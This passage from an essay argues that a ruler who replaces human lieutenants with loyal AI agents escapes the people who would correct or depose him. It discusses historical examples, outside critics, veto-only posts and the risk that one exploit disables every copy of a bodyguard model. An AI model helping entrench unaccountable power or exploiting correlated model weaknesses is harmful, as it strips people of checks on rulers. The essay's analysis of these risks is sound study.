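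The calculation also assumes that the ruler knows how much damage his errors do. If he thinks locked exits are harmless, he will count their damage as zero and see no reason to add lieutenants or critics to prevent it. He might still want critics to catch mistakes he can imagine making, and happen to learn about the exits from them.

Mao still led the Chinese Communist Party when he died in 1976, long after the famine caused by his Great Leap Forward. Khrushchev's meat campaign did far less harm, but it counted against him when he lost power. Whether these two men kept power depended less on the size of the error than on whether the people around them were able and willing to act on it. If loyal AI agents held those people's jobs, a ruler would be in much less danger of losing power over his errors.

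A badly informed state might still lose out to better-governed rivals over time. Kulveit and colleagues observe that societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they relied on people to function. They warn that AI could remove this limit too. Even where the limit holds, a ruler won't worry about a collapse they don't expect to live to see.

Critics without authority are an alternative to lieutenants. The ruler could hire foreign fire engineers, give them access to every factory and let them publish their findings, and they would have no troops to turn against him. METR could similarly contradict Anthropic without gaining any control over it. But Anthropic can't expel a critic without alarming people it needs, whereas a ruler who needs nobody's trust can send the engineers home as soon as they publish something about fire exits. If the engineers expect that,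 they may leave the exits out of their findings.

A ruler has the strongest reason to let people veto decisions where an error would destroy him. If his bodyguards are all copies of one model, a single exploit could disable every one of them. A mistaken missile warning could start a nuclear war. But the people who command guards or missiles are also the best placed to overthrow him.

A ruler can reduce that danger by giving some people the power to stop an action but not to start one. An officer in Petrov's position who can cancel a launch but not order one is of limited use to a plotter. A ruler who thought carefully about correlated errors might therefore keep a few people in such posts. He would have much less reason to keep the thousands of officials who decide what happens to an order about factory doors.
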